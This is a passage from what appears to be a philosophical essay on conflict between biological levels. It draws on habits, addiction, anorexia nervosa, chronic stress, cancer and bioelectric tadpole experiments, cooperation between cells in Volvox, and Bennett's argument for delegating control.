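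Di Paolo and colleagues call the neurons' stability a minimal self-sustaining identity and conclude that light has positive value for the robot. That conclusion depends on a link between stability and light-seeking, which artificial evolution created by rewarding the two together. A neuron's limits are not defined in terms of light, so a robot might in principle stay stable in the dark. The words "in most cases" matter for the same reason, because a robot that moves away from the light while its neurons stay within range has nothing to prompt it to change.

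The recovery was also slow. Di Paolo's robots could survive a long period of failure because they didn't feed on light. If they had, they would have faced the same problem as the energy store, and some might have run out of energy before their connections finished changing.

### Destroying one's own support

One objection to the argument is that a higher level depends on its parts, so whatever harms them harms it too, and its values should favour their health. Any higher-level process whose values did not would have disappeared long ago.

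The energy store shows why the harm can continue for some time. Suppose the higher level's success at each step equals the energy it spends. If it spends 8 units a step, its success totals 160 by step 20, when the agent fails and the success ends. If it spent only 5, the store would stay at 80 indefinitely, but the total would be only 100 at step 20 and would not reach 160 until step 32. If the higher level's survival depends on its results over any ten steps, spending 8 looks better until the agent fails.

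Natural selection does not reliably protect the parts either. Selection removes a harmful pattern only if the pattern recurs over generations and reduces the number of offspring. A person's way of working may be new, or may do its damage after they have had children.

The objection is partly right, though. Value is an effect on viability, so if the parts are irreplaceable, wearing them out is eventually bad for the higher level too. The conflict is then between what benefits the higher level in the short term and what both levels need in the long term. A conflict between the levels can last only if the higher level can replace the parts. For example, a firm that wears out its staff can stay in business for decades if enough people apply for the jobs.

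### If all value is metabolic

On Weber's single-source view, the first premise is false. An employee who damages their heart to finish reports has simply made a mistake, and talk of higher-level values makes that mistake seem more respectable than it is.

Most of the argument still holds if we replace the premise with the weaker claim that some higher-level process steers the parts towards something other than what they need. The calculation for the energy store is the same whether the energy is used for a real value, a mistaken belief or nothing at all. Someone who agrees with Heras-Escribano and colleagues that cells have no norms can also accept this version, because a cell can lose its ability to maintain itself whether or not it has norms.

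If all value is metabolic, the employee loses nothing by giving up work they love unless their health suffers. This is hard to believe, though a defender of this view could say that losing such work usually does affect a person's health.

The two views also suggest different remedies. If the employee is making a mistake, information such as a worrying blood pressure reading might be enough to change their behaviour. A self-sustaining habit may continue even when the person understands the danger, because each late night helps cause the next. This is only a rough test, since people ignore good advice for many reasons and a habit may weaken once someone knows what it is doing to them.

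### Conflict between parts at one level

Craver and Bechtel's account suggests another objection. If each causal step links one component to another, then a component causes the harm in every example. When a drinker damages their liver, the brain circuits behind the craving move the arm that lifts the glass, and the blood carries the alcohol to the liver. The conflict seems to be between two organs, the brain and the liver, with the person as a whole adding no further cause.

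This is correct for some cases, such as Varela's nervous and immune systems. It is also correct for Rohde and Di Paolo's robot, where the trouble was between one neuron and three connections in the same network.

In other cases, one can test the objection by replacing the parts. Some patients who receive a new liver because alcohol damaged their first return to heavy drinking, which can damage the new liver too. The new cells come from another person but are harmed by the same behaviour, so the explanation is unlikely to lie in some peculiarity of the original liver. The brain could still be the only other party to the conflict, since it has not been replaced.

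Ruling that out would require changing something outside the brain that helps to sustain the drinking. Egbert and Barandiaran argue that a habit exists partly outside the head. In their model, if the surroundings prevent the robot from repeating a behaviour, the stored records fade and the habit ends. If a drinker cuts down after moving away from the friends they drank with, part of the cause was a change in a pattern that included the friends, the pub and the routine as well as the brain. The objector can correctly answer that moving house also affected the brain. But the brain would probably not have changed in this way if the routine had continued, so an explanation that mentions only organs leaves out something that made a difference.

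Describing the conflict in terms of organs also doesn't show that it really takes place at that level, since one could go further down and describe it in terms of cells or molecules. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) similarly concludes that if a mind consists of smaller agents, an idea it traces to Thomas Nagel and Marvin Minsky, then no level is privileged as the place where agency belongs. The argument requires only that a higher-level process helps to explain why the parts come to harm, not that any level is privileged.

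### Programmed cell death

Cells die routinely in a healthy body. In a human embryo, the hand begins as a paddle, and the fingers separate when the cells between them die. A tadpole's tail disappears in much the same way. In this process, called programmed cell death, a cell dismantles itself in response to signals from its surroundings or from inside. An adult's gut lining and blood lose billions of cells every day. If all of this counts as conflict between levels, the argument seems to imply that the normal working of a healthy body is disastrous.

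Each of these cells moves past the limits of its viability, and the body's organisation helps cause this, so the cells meet the definition of being "destabilised". The argument's conclusion is therefore true of a normal hand, but this doesn't show that anything has gone wrong. Identifying damage also requires checking whether the losses undermine something the higher level needs.

The answer depends largely on whether lost cells are replaced. In a healthy gut lining, new cells appear about as fast as old ones die, so the tissue is like an energy store that is refilled as fast as it drains. An adult replaces only about one per cent of heart muscle cells a year, or less, so a person who loses many of them in a heart attack doesn't get them back. The liver can regrow after a surgeon removes more than half of it, but years of heavy drinking can leave scars that it never fully repairs. Whether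 an organ recovers can thus also depend on how fast the damage comes and how long it lasts.

Someone might instead call a sacrifice normal if natural selection has favoured it. This fits the embryo's hand but gives no guidance about a new way of working, which selection has neither favoured nor rejected. It also doesn't show that the sacrifice is harmless to the part, since the cells between the fingers still die even though their death is useful.

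When the parts of a system are people, replacing one does not undo the harm to that person. An employee whose health fails loses years they wanted to live, and hiring a successor does not restore those years. A cell between two fingers, by contrast, probably has at most its own survival at stake.

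## Three human cases: habits, self-starvation and chronic stress

People sometimes damage their bodies for something they value, such as a way of life, an ideal of how they should look or a reputation at work. Each of these could be the kind of higher-level value that the four-premise argument requires, with organs or cells as the parts it harms. But an explanation without conflict between levels may fit the same facts.

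### When a habit is bad

The enactive account makes it hard to see how a habit could be bad. Each cigarette helps keep a smoking habit going, so smoking is good for the habit by definition. It is also strange that the habit should endanger the smoker's life, since the habit depends on the smoker being alive. Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese (2019), in *The Enactive Approach to Habits*, argue that this puzzle arises only if we treat a habit as an isolated unit. In their view, a person's habits form a network in which each can help or hinder the others. The habits that go with a particular activity make up what they call a regional identity, such as being a musician or a parent.

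Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese imagine Alice, a professional cellist who climbs mountains as a hobby and campaigns for veganism. If she injures her hand on a climb, she can't rehearse, so climbing can be bad for her cello playing without being a bad habit. It would become one if she kept climbing at the expense of other things the situation called for. They define a bad habit as one that maintains itself but harms the person's well-being, because it consistently overrules other relevant actions and habits. By well-being they mean, roughly, that a person's identities fit together and that the person still sees many different things as worth doing.

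The definition works well for someone who plays video games instead of doing homework or seeing friends. The player has a bad habit even if they are perfectly healthy. In extreme cases the body suffers too. Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese mention a player who died of exhaustion after two days of continuous play.

However, homework and gaming are both activities of the same person, so a clash between them is not a conflict between levels. The four-premise argument requires harm to organs or cells, which can occur without a bad habit in this sense. Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese discuss such a case and leave it unresolved. A woman belongs to a wine-tasting group, and drinking wine fits her meals, friendships and idea of who she is. For years the habit doesn't override her other activities, but it may be ruining her health. By their definition, it becomes bad only when illness begins to keep her from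 doing other things.

The drinking case fits the argument better than the gaming case does. The higher-level value is the woman's identity as a member of the group, which the other members help to sustain. That identity leads her to drink, which damages her liver cells. The signal fails because liver disease often causes no obvious symptoms until it is advanced.

Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese describe a simulation by Matthew Egbert and Lola Cañamero that shows what an effective signal might do. The simulated agent could form habits and sense its own blood sugar level. In several trials, only habits that kept blood sugar within safe limits lasted. Because the agent's behaviour depended partly on what it sensed inside its body, an unstable body disrupted its habits. The wine drinker's liver has no comparable influence on her evenings with the group.

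### Addiction as a way of life

Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese describe addiction as one regional identity taking control of the whole person. A nightclub where someone used to dance and meet people becomes a place to buy drugs. Hobbies, work and family gradually lose their appeal, so less and less competes with the drug. The person may feel frustrated at having lost the rest of their life, and a relapse relieves that frustration because the drug is one of the few things they still know how to enjoy.

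Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese use this account to explain why patients who intend to stop using drugs nevertheless smuggle them into treatment, and why many understate how much they use. On this view, they are protecting a way of life that treatment threatens. That way of life is the higher-level value, and it harms the body through the drug. The body's strong signal makes the harm worse, because once the body has adapted to a drug, withdrawal is often the person's most urgent feeling, and the quickest way to relieve it is to take more.

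Psychologists and neuroscientists usually take a simpler view. A habit is an association between a cue and a response, which forms when someone repeats the response often enough in the same setting. Someone who has always smoked with coffee reaches for a cigarette when the coffee arrives. On this view, the damage to the lungs is a side effect, and the habit has no identity of its own to preserve.

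Both views predict that old surroundings will encourage a relapse. Smuggling distinguishes them better because it takes planning. Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese also mention a smoker on a long flight who has to find a way to avoid detection. A fixed response to a familiar cue can't explain such planning. But a defender of the simpler view can add a craving to the explanation, since people plan how to get what they crave. On that account, the conflict is between one desire and others in the same brain. If patients whose cravings had stopped still tried to keep the rest of their old life, such as its company and routines, that would support the identity view.

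Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese also suggest that psychedelic drugs, combined with psychological support, might disrupt the whole network of habits enough for it to settle into a healthier arrangement. They cite a study in which smokers received psilocybin and cognitive behavioural therapy. A year later, 67 per cent were not smoking, and after an average of 30 months, 60 per cent were not. These success rates are high, but the study had only 15 participants and no control group. Even a larger study with the same result would not show that a network of habits had reorganised, because the treatment might just have weakened the craving for nicotine.

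### Anorexia nervosa and the failure of hunger

People with anorexia nervosa persistently eat too little to stay healthy, and usually have an intense fear of gaining weight. Steinglass and Walsh (2016) report in *Neurobiological model of the persistence of anorexia nervosa* that about 1 per cent of women have the illness, and that young women who have it die at six or more times the rate expected for their age. They also report that about three-quarters of adolescents in treatment studies were in partial or full remission a year later.

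In self-starvation, the higher-level value might be an ideal of thinness or self-control that is part of a person's self-image and that other people may reinforce with compliments. This ideal affects the body through decisions about food, and the resulting lack of energy can damage the heart, bones and other organs. Hunger should prevent this but fails to. Columbia's Zuckerman Institute notes in *New Study Reveals Key Differences in Brain Activity in People with Anorexia Nervosa* that patients' eating stays restricted even when they want to change, so they have not simply chosen an ideal over their health.

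*Keep your interoceptive streams under control* (Barca and Pezzulo, 2020) describes two ways in which hunger might fail. It uses active inference, a theory in which the brain weights predictions and bodily signals by their precision. In one account, which fits older theories about concern with body size, a goal for the body has far too much precision, so it outweighs the body's needs when the person decides what to do. The person also fails to revise the goal as they become more ill.

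Barca and Pezzulo propose that the signals from inside the person's body are unusually noisy. The person has trouble telling hunger from fullness or tiredness, and their sense of self, which is partly based on such signals, becomes unclear too. Going without food makes one signal stronger, which may reduce the uncertainty for a while. But Barca and Pezzulo think this strategy is dangerous and largely self-defeating. They compare it to turning up a radio with poor reception, which makes the noise louder along with the song. Repeating one behaviour also prevents the person from learning what other bodily signals mean.

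A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how the two explanations differ. Suppose that the brain estimates how urgently the body needs food on a scale from 0 to 10. The body's signals indicate 9, but the person expects 1. As with the bent elbow, the estimate is an average of the two, weighted by precision:

| Explanation | Precision of the expectation | Precision of the signals | Estimated need | Estimated need if the signals' precision rises to 9 |
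|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal with too much precision | 9 | 1 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Noisy signals | 1 | 1/9 | 1.8 | 8.2 |

The initial estimates are the same because they depend only on the ratio of the precisions. But someone with an overly precise goal is confident in the estimate, while someone with noisy signals is unsure of it and would benefit much more from clearer signals.

Barca and Pezzulo propose a similar test to compare their account with one by Martin Paulus and colleagues, in which patients have very strong expectations about sensations from their internal organs and restrict food to avoid those sensations. Researchers could stimulate the insula, a brain region that processes signals from inside the body, to change how precise those signals are. This should affect how patients sense their bodies if Barca and Pezzulo are right, but not necessarily if Paulus and colleagues are right,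 because patients would largely ignore the signals anyway. Barca and Pezzulo call both accounts speculative and suggest the two might be true of different patients.

Some evidence suggests that patients sense their bodies differently. In a study that Barca and Pezzulo describe, patients' stomachs emptied more slowly after a meal, and they felt fuller and less hungry than other participants. The differences shrank after treatment, so they may have been a result of the illness rather than its cause. According to *Gastrointestinal Interoception and Relapse in Anorexia Nervosa*, researchers know much less about how patients sense the gut than about how they sense their heartbeat and breathing.

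Only the explanation with an overly precise goal clearly fits the argument about levels, because in it an ideal overrides the needs of organs. In Barca and Pezzulo's proposal, the signals from lower levels are faulty, and the harmful behaviour is an attempt to cope with that. An ideal may still play a part, since they suggest that concern about body size may explain why patients don't seek a constant feeling of fullness instead, which would also be a clear signal.

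### Anorexia nervosa as a habit

Steinglass and Walsh think the illness persists because restricted eating becomes a habit. At first, compliments or a sense of achievement reward the person for dieting. With repetition, the start of a meal is enough to trigger the behaviour, even if the rewards stop. In the account based on an overly precise goal, the goal still drives every refusal of food, but in the habit account it may have started the behaviour and then become almost irrelevant. If so, arguing with patients about their ideals would do little to help.

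If restriction is a habit, patients' food choices should involve the dorsal striatum, a brain region that helps control habitual actions. Foerde, Steinglass and colleagues tested this with brain scans in *Neural Mechanisms Supporting Maladaptive Food Choices in Anorexia Nervosa* (2015). According to Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, 21 women with anorexia and 21 healthy people took part.

Steinglass and Walsh, who worked on the study, report that participants first rated foods for healthiness and taste. For each participant, the researchers then picked a food she had rated neutral on both and asked her to choose between it and each of 75 others. Participants knew they would receive one of their choices as a snack, so they had a reason to choose honestly. The patients chose high-fat foods much less often than the healthy participants did. Only the patients' choices were strongly related to activity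 in the dorsal striatum. Activity in the brain's main reward regions did not differ significantly between the groups. Among patients, activity in the circuits that connect the striatum with the front of the brain helped predict how much they ate the next day.

Steinglass and Walsh say that this was not a definitive test of whether restricted eating is a habit. The dorsal striatum has other functions, and its link with eating is only a correlation. Daphna Shohamy, another of the researchers, says in Columbia News' *Eating Disorder Study Shows How the Brain Dictates Food Choices* that they don't know what is driving it. One result seems to favour an active goal. When patients had to choose between health and taste, they chose the food they considered healthier more often than other participants did. Someone acting purely from habit would have little reason to choose so consistently when the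 pairs of foods were unfamiliar.

Dieting alone doesn't seem to explain the striatal finding. In *Restrictive eating across a spectrum from healthy to unhealthy*, Foerde, Schebendach and colleagues (2022) compared 110 women, including healthy dieters. Striatal activity during food choices was most pronounced in the women with anorexia nervosa.

Evidence from treatment is mixed on whether activity in the caudate, a part of the striatum, drives patients' food choices. Foerde, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Changes in brain and behavior during food-based decision-making following treatment of anorexia nervosa*, scanned 24 patients when they entered hospital and again after treatment. The patients' caudate activity differed from that of healthy women only before treatment, yet on average they chose much the same foods both times. If this activity were driving their choices, one would expect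 the choices to have changed too. However, a difference that is significant before treatment and not afterwards doesn't prove that the activity changed. The patients whose caudate activity fell most also tended to choose more high-fat foods than before.

More direct tests of habit have given less support to the habit explanation. *Avoidance habit learning in adolescents and young women with anorexia nervosa* (2025) compared 45 young patients with 45 healthy participants on an avoidance-learning task that measured how habitual their responses became. The patients did not form stronger habits, but they performed better overall, which may reflect an excessive pursuit of goals. Their illness might still become habitual over a longer period, and avoiding something in an experiment is very different from refusing a meal. The food-choice evidence is also limited, since *Altered value-based decision-making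 in anorexia nervosa*, a systematic review, found that most such studies of acutely ill patients came from one research group.

That group has since provided evidence for an explanation that involves no conflict between levels. In *Different Brain Regions Support Deliberation during Food Choice in Disordered and Healthy Eating*, Muratore, Hartnett and colleagues (2026) asked 30 patients and 29 healthy women to rate foods and then choose between pairs of them. Both groups' choices were equally consistent with their own ratings, and both groups took longer when the two foods had similar ratings. A model in which people gather evidence until they have enough to decide fitted both groups equally well. The patients seemed to decide in the ordinary way but to start from different preferences. Both groups showed activity in the hippocampus while they deliberated, but the patients also used the striatum.

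On this explanation, the brain of someone with anorexia nervosa gives foods unusual values and then chooses normally. The other organs suffer from its choices, but no process above the level of organs has interests that conflict with theirs. This explains how patients choose but not where the unusual values come from. An ideal of thinness might be one source and starvation itself another. Steinglass and Walsh think that starvation's effects on the brain probably alter decisions. If starvation is a source, the harm to the body would help to sustain the preferences that cause it, and part of the explanation would run upward. Treatment provides modest support for this, because patients' psychological symptoms improve as they recover physically, although Foerde and colleagues found that their restricted eating often doesn't improve.

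### Allostasis and its cost

Chronic stress can harm people who eat well and have no addictions. The body makes some adjustments in advance, because waiting until something had gone wrong would often be too late. For example, a speaker's heart beats faster before they start talking. Physiologists call this allostasis, or stability through change. In 1993, Bruce McEwen and Eliot Stellar introduced the term allostatic load for the wear on the body from making such adjustments too often or for too long.

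*The energetic cost of allostasis and allostatic load* (2022) explains this harm in terms of energy. A body can use only a limited amount, and every stress response takes some of it. In this model, as described in *Glucocorticoid effects on the brain*, serious harm may begin when stress competes for energy with growth, maintenance and repair. Tissues that constantly renew themselves would then be especially vulnerable.

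Suppose the employee who stayed up to finish a report works like this for years. The higher-level value is their reputation for reliability and the firm's practice of rewarding it. When they think about letting people down, the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, releases a hormone that acts on the pituitary gland. The pituitary then releases another hormone, which makes the adrenal glands produce cortisol. Cortisol enters cells throughout the body and changes which genes are active. This helps release stored energy, but over the years it can raise blood pressure and weaken bones.

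Cortisol acts on the brain to reduce its own production, but this feedback loop responds to the amount of cortisol and not to the damage. The employee can't feel their bones getting thinner, and coffee hides some of the tiredness that might have made them stop.

### Stress hormones in a dish

Bobba-Alves, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Cellular allostatic load is linked to increased energy expenditure and accelerated biological aging*, studied what long exposure to a stress hormone does to human cells. They used fibroblasts, which produce connective tissue and help wounds heal, from three unrelated donors. They exposed some of the cells continuously to a glucocorticoid, the class of hormones that includes cortisol, and followed them across their lifespan. The exposed cells used about 60 per cent more energy than untreated ones.

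Normal fibroblasts can divide only a limited number of times, so researchers can measure their lifespan in divisions. Picard (2022), in *Does the Energetic Cost of Stress Accelerate Biological Aging and Shorten Lifespan?*, reports results from cells kept for up to ten months. Some received dexamethasone, a synthetic glucocorticoid, and others received a low dose of a chemical that blocks an enzyme cells need to produce usable energy. Under the two treatments, cells used 62 to 108 per cent more energy than untreated cells and divided 20 to 40 per cent fewer times before they stopped.

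The treated cells showed other signs of faster ageing. Age-related chemical marks on their DNA changed more quickly, and their telomeres, the protective ends of chromosomes, shortened faster. The telomere result is open to question. *Prolonged Glucocorticoid Exposure Does Not Accelerate Telomere Shortening in Cultured Human Fibroblasts* reports no acceleration in the same type of cell, perhaps because the donors, dose or length of exposure differed. Its finding doesn't contradict the results on energy use or the number of divisions.

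Two quite different treatments made cells use more energy and divide fewer times, so the extra energy use may link stress to ageing. But the treatments may instead have damaged the cells, with the damage shortening their lives and the repairs using the extra energy. The cells also didn't run out of fuel, as the energy store in the earlier model did, because researchers give cultured cells fresh nutrients. In a body, stress in one organ may leave less energy for another, but a dish of only fibroblasts can't show that competition.

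The experiments support one link in the chain from a person's values to their cells. Constant exposure to a stress hormone for months can make fibroblasts use more energy and shorten their lives. The researchers added the hormone themselves, so the results would be the same if it had come from a deadline, a bereavement or an asthma tablet. In a healthy person, cortisol rises and falls over the day, and the liver breaks it down. Many of the cells most important to health, such as heart muscle cells, hardly divide, so a 30 per cent reduction in the number of divisions doesn't mean a 30 per cent shorter life for a person.

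Cushing's syndrome is a useful comparison. It exposes the body to too much cortisol, often because of a small pituitary tumour. The tumour has nothing to do with what the person values, but they can still develop high blood pressure and fragile bones. It is less clear whether their cells also age faster. *The aging paradox of Cushing's syndrome* raises the possibility of prolonged stress without clear signs of cell ageing, but also describes ways glucocorticoids such as cortisol might age cells without shortening their telomeres, for example by damaging mitochondria.

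Chronic stress also has an explanation that involves only the body's own needs. Cortisol helps people survive an infection or an injury, but it also wears the body down. As with a fever, the benefit and the harm both affect the same metabolism. On this view, the overworked employee's body is responding to a deadline as if it were a physical danger, so it suffers the harm without getting the benefit, and no separate value conflicts with the body's needs. Many people under chronic stress are worried about debt or a violent neighbour rather than pursuing an ideal.

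This explains the hormone's effects, but not why a deadline triggers the stress response in one employee and not in a colleague who cares less about it. The reason might be that the first employee wants to keep a reputation for reliability, but it could also be that the colleague sleeps better, has more savings or can refuse extra work. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change how much the deadline matters to people while keeping their hours, sleep and pay the same, and then measure their cortisol and health over several years.

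## How lower levels break away and what holds the levels together

The stress hormones of an overworked employee are an example of a higher level harming its parts, and cancer is the reverse. Some of a person's cells keep dividing when the body doesn't need them, invade healthy tissue and may kill the person. The cancer cells usually die too, since they depend on the body. Rare exceptions include a cancer whose cells pass from one dog to another when they mate. This lineage of cells has outlived the dog in which it arose by thousands of years.

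### Selection among mutated cells

On the usual account, which the American pathologist Peter Nowell set out in 1976, a tumour is a product of natural selection inside the body. Cells copy their DNA imperfectly. Some errors make a cell divide faster, or survive when it would normally die, and its descendants inherit them. Suppose that one cell in a million has a mutation that lets it leave 10 per cent more descendants in each round of division (an invented figure). After t rounds, the ratio of mutated to normal cells is:

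1.1ᵗ / 1,000,000

The two kinds of cells are equally common after about 145 rounds, and by then some of the mutated cells may have acquired further harmful mutations. This account doesn't attribute aims to cells. The mutation spreads because it speeds up division, regardless of how that later affects the body.

Selection explains why tumours often return after chemotherapy. The drug kills most of the cells, but any that happen to be resistant survive and multiply. Mutations also explain why people who inherit a faulty copy of TP53, a gene that helps stop damaged cells from dividing, have a very high risk of cancer.

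But cells with such mutations often behave normally. In 2015, Iñigo Martincorena and colleagues found that 18 to 32 per cent of cells in normal eyelid skin carried mutations that gave them a competitive advantage, many in genes linked to cancer. A defender of the selection account can reply that a cell usually needs several mutations to become cancerous. Healthy tissue may also restrain cells that have some of them.

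### Cells that lose sight of larger goals

Levin thinks communication between cells provides much of this restraint. He compares agents by their "cognitive light cone", the size in space and time of the largest goal they can pursue. Pezzulo and Levin contrast a bacterium, which tracks the sugar around it, with a person who works to stabilise food prices over the next century. A single cell regulates its own chemistry over micrometres and minutes, but a network of cells can rebuild a salamander's lost limb.

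Levin (2019), in *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"*, defines an individual by the scale of the goals it can pursue. On this definition, a cell that stops receiving signals from its tissue becomes a smaller individual, and the rest of the body becomes its surroundings. Levin therefore denies that cancer cells are more selfish than healthy tissues, since both look after themselves and the cancer cell's self has only shrunk.

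He adds that cells connected by gap junctions can't cheat one another, because whatever one does to its neighbour flows back to it. Suppose two cells each have 10 units of a nutrient and one takes 4 from the other, leaving 14 and 6. If the junction lets the nutrient even out, both end up with 10 again, and the cell that took the nutrient gains nothing. However, gap junctions carry only ions and small molecules. A mutation that speeds up division stays in the cell's DNA and passes only to its descendants, so coupling doesn't prevent that kind of cheating.

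Some older experiments fit Levin's view. *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* lists cases in which researchers injected carcinoma cells into early mammalian embryos and the embryos developed normally. The best-known experiment used cells from an unusual tumour that closely resembles embryonic tissue, so other cancers may be harder to control. Levin also says that animals that regenerate well tend to get less cancer.

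The two accounts can both be true, since selection may favour cells that stop responding to their neighbours. They place different emphasis on whether signals alone can make a cell with a cancer-causing gene behave normally, and whether a genetically normal cell can be made to behave like a cancer cell.

### Changing the voltage of tadpole cells

In *Transmembrane voltage potential of somatic cells controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis at long-range* (2014), Chernet and Levin tested the first possibility in the frog *Xenopus laevis*. They injected messenger RNA for a human oncogene (a cancer-causing gene) into one cell of a 16-cell embryo. Up to half of such embryos develop tumour-like growths. The growths had more dividing cells than the surrounding tissue, were short of oxygen, and were more acidic inside (pH 6.6 rather than 7.4).

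Tumour cells tend to be depolarised, meaning the inside of the cell is less negative than usual. Chernet and Levin made cells elsewhere in the embryo more negative, or hyperpolarised, by giving them an extra potassium channel. Tumours caused by the oncogene Gli1 became 29 per cent less common, and those caused by another oncogene, Xrel3, became 35 or 39 per cent less common (the paper gives both figures). Tumours from a third oncogene, KRAS, became 37.5 per cent less common when the embryos grew in water with more chloride, which also hyperpolarises cells. Many embryos had no visible tumour even though they contained plenty of the oncogene's protein.

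A further experiment identified CLIC1 as one of the chloride channels involved. In it, high chloride reduced KRAS tumours by 31.5 per cent on its own and by 44.3 per cent when distant cells also had extra copies of CLIC1. A defective version of the channel blocked the reduction.

Light gave the researchers more control over timing. Chernet, Adams and colleagues (2016), in *Use of genetically encoded, light-gated ion translocators to control tumorigenesis*, put light-sensitive proteins into the same cells as KRAS. One was a pump that moves hydrogen ions out of the cell, and the other was a channel that lets positive ions leave. After 24 hours of light, tumours appeared in 32 per cent fewer embryos with the pump and 31 per cent fewer with the channel than in unlit embryos with the same proteins. When the researchers switched on the channel only after tumours had formed, 31 per cent more tadpoles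 lost their tumours than in the unlit group. Three drugs that interfere with cancer signalling did not change how many tadpoles had tumours.

There is also evidence that genetically normal cells can behave like cancer cells. *Beyond Neurons* describes how researchers depolarised "instructor" cells in tadpoles without adding an oncogene or damaging DNA. Pigment cells then multiplied and invaded blood vessels and the brain. Depolarising instructor cells in the head was enough to change pigment cells in the tail.

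### What the experiments say about the two accounts

These results are evidence against the view that an oncogene determines a cell's fate regardless of its surroundings. They are weaker evidence against the selection account, which can treat voltage as part of the environment in which cells compete. The tadpole tumours grow from an injected oncogene within days, so they can't show how selection produces a human tumour over decades.

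The experiments also don't show that the cells regained a larger goal. Chernet and Levin propose that voltage affects the movement of butyrate, a molecule that gut bacteria produce. According to *Xenopus Models of Cancer*, they suggest that tumour cells take up more butyrate, which inhibits enzymes that regulate genes and so slows cell division. If that is right, hyperpolarisation may work much as an ordinary drug does. As with the two-headed flatworms, signals between cells might also explain the results without any influence of the whole on its parts.

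The gap junctions themselves provide a more direct test of Levin's view, and the result was unexpected. Chernet, Fields and Levin (2015), in *Long-range gap junctional signaling controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis in Xenopus laevis embryos*, found that a small dye passed from the tumours into healthy tissue in all five embryos they examined, so the tumour cells had not lost their connections. They then blocked gap junctions in some embryos and added more permeable ones in others. With KRAS alone, 35 per cent of embryos developed tumours. The changes, in percentage points, were:

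| Where they altered the junctions | Blocked junctions | More permeable junctions |
|---|---|---|
| Same side as the oncogene | −6.6 | Slight fall, not significant |
| Opposite side | −15.8 | Rise |
| Both sides | −5.8 | Rise |

The significant rises were between 6.4 and 11.4 points. If isolation causes cancer, blocking the junctions should have produced more tumours, not fewer. Other evidence does suggest that isolation causes cancer. Chernet and colleagues cite mice that lack one gap junction protein and develop 25 times as many spontaneous liver tumours.

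To explain their results, they suggest that the left and right sides of the embryo signal to each other to slow cell division. In their model, blocking junctions on the healthy side makes that side signal more strongly, which suppresses the tumour on the other side. They chose some of the model's numbers themselves, including a 50 per cent increase in signalling, so its close fit to the data is not strong evidence. But the model also predicted that the effect would depend on whether the blocked cells and the oncogene were separated left to right or back to belly, and a further experiment confirmed this.

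Whether connected cells stay cooperative therefore depends on which signals pass between them. Most of these tadpole experiments come from one laboratory. *Cancer: A bioelectric disease?*, a 2026 review, describes abnormal voltage as a consequence of cancer-causing genes and, in some contexts, also a cause of malignant behaviour.

### How cells gave up their own reproduction

Neither account of cancer explains why most cells cooperate. The ancestors of animals lived as single cells, and any cell that helped others instead of dividing should have left fewer descendants. The evolutionary biologist Richard Michod explains the evolution of this cooperation as a transfer of fitness from cells to the organism.

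His main example is the green alga *Volvox*. Its single-celled relative *Chlamydomonas* can't swim while it divides, because it has to withdraw its two flagella first. *Volvox* splits the two jobs between around 2,000 small cells, which keep the colony swimming and do not normally reproduce, and up to 16 large cells, which produce the next generation.

The advantage depends on how costly it is to do both jobs. Let b be a cell's contribution to reproduction and v its contribution to survival. A cell on its own has fitness b × v, because it has to survive in order to reproduce. In a group, some cells can supply b and others v, so the group's fitness is the average b times the average v. With invented numbers:

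| Two cells | Fitness of each cell alone | Fitness of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Both do both jobs (b = v = 0.4) | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| One reproduces (b = 1, v = 0), the other swims (b = 0, v = 1) | 0 | 0.25 |

Specialisation has raised the group's fitness and reduced the fitness of each cell alone to zero. Natural selection can no longer favour either cell without the other, although nothing literally moves from the cells to the group. Specialisation would make no difference to the group's fitness if a cell could manage 0.5 at each job, and would reduce it if a cell could manage more. One level up, a termite soldier that can't feed itself depends on its colony in a similar way.

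The transfer is reversible. In *Volvox* with a mutation in the gene regA, the swimming cells grow large and start to reproduce, which leaves the colony less able to swim. Such a cell benefits from the mutation only if its offspring can survive the damage to the colony.

### Shared descent and policing

A swimming cell that never reproduces can still pass on its genes through the reproductive cells, because all of them descend from one cell and are genetically almost identical. In biologists' usual formula, a gene for helping spreads if:

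rB > C

Here B is the benefit to the recipient, C the cost to the helper, and r their relatedness. Between identical cells r is 1, so selection favours any help for which B exceeds C. Between unrelated cells r is zero, and selection favours helping only if the helper gets something back. Starting each generation from a single cell also keeps selfish mutations from accumulating, since a mutation in a skin cell dies with the body.

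Social amoebae provide good experimental evidence for this. They live alone while food lasts. When it runs out, thousands gather and some die to form a stalk, which lifts the others as spores. In 2011, Jennie Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues kept relatedness among the amoebae low and found that cheating mutants spread. Some of these mutants could leave a group unable to form a stalk. When relatedness was high, selection within groups was too weak for such mutants to take over.

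Even cells that start out identical acquire mutations, so the body also has defenses against abnormal cells. The TP53 gene can make a cell with damaged DNA stop dividing or kill itself, and the immune system destroys some abnormal cells. People who take drugs to suppress their immune system after an organ transplant develop cancer about twice as often as the general population, though many of the extra cases involve viruses. Elephants have at least 20 copies of TP53, which may help explain why they don't get far more cancer than mice, even though they have far more cells that could become cancerous.

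Policing sacrifices some cells for the benefit of the whole, as do the cell deaths that shape an embryo's hand. A body that kept every cell viable would soon be full of tumours, so the levels can hold together without being in harmony.

### Bennett's argument for delegation

Policing suggests that a whole should control its parts tightly. Bennett (2024), in *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?*, argues that too much control makes the whole less adaptable and can cause parts to break away. His argument uses these definitions:

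- A *program* is a set of possible states of the world, and it is true when the world is in one of them.
- A system's *vocabulary* is the finite set of programs that it can embody. A *statement* is a set of these that can all be true together.
- A *policy* is a statement that constrains what the system does. It is correct for a task if, given the task's inputs, it allows exactly the correct outputs.
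- The *weakness* of a policy is the number of statements that include it. A weaker policy leaves more possibilities open.

For example, "answer every customer today" is a weaker rule than "answer every customer today, by telephone, in the order they wrote".

Bennett first argues that among policies that fit past experience equally well, the weakest is the most likely to suit a new task. He then argues that what a lower level's policy allows becomes the vocabulary of the level above, just as what cells can do together determines what an organ can do. A larger vocabulary gives the higher level more scope for weak policies. He concludes that adaptability at a higher level requires weak constraints at the lower one, so systems should delegate control as far down as possible.

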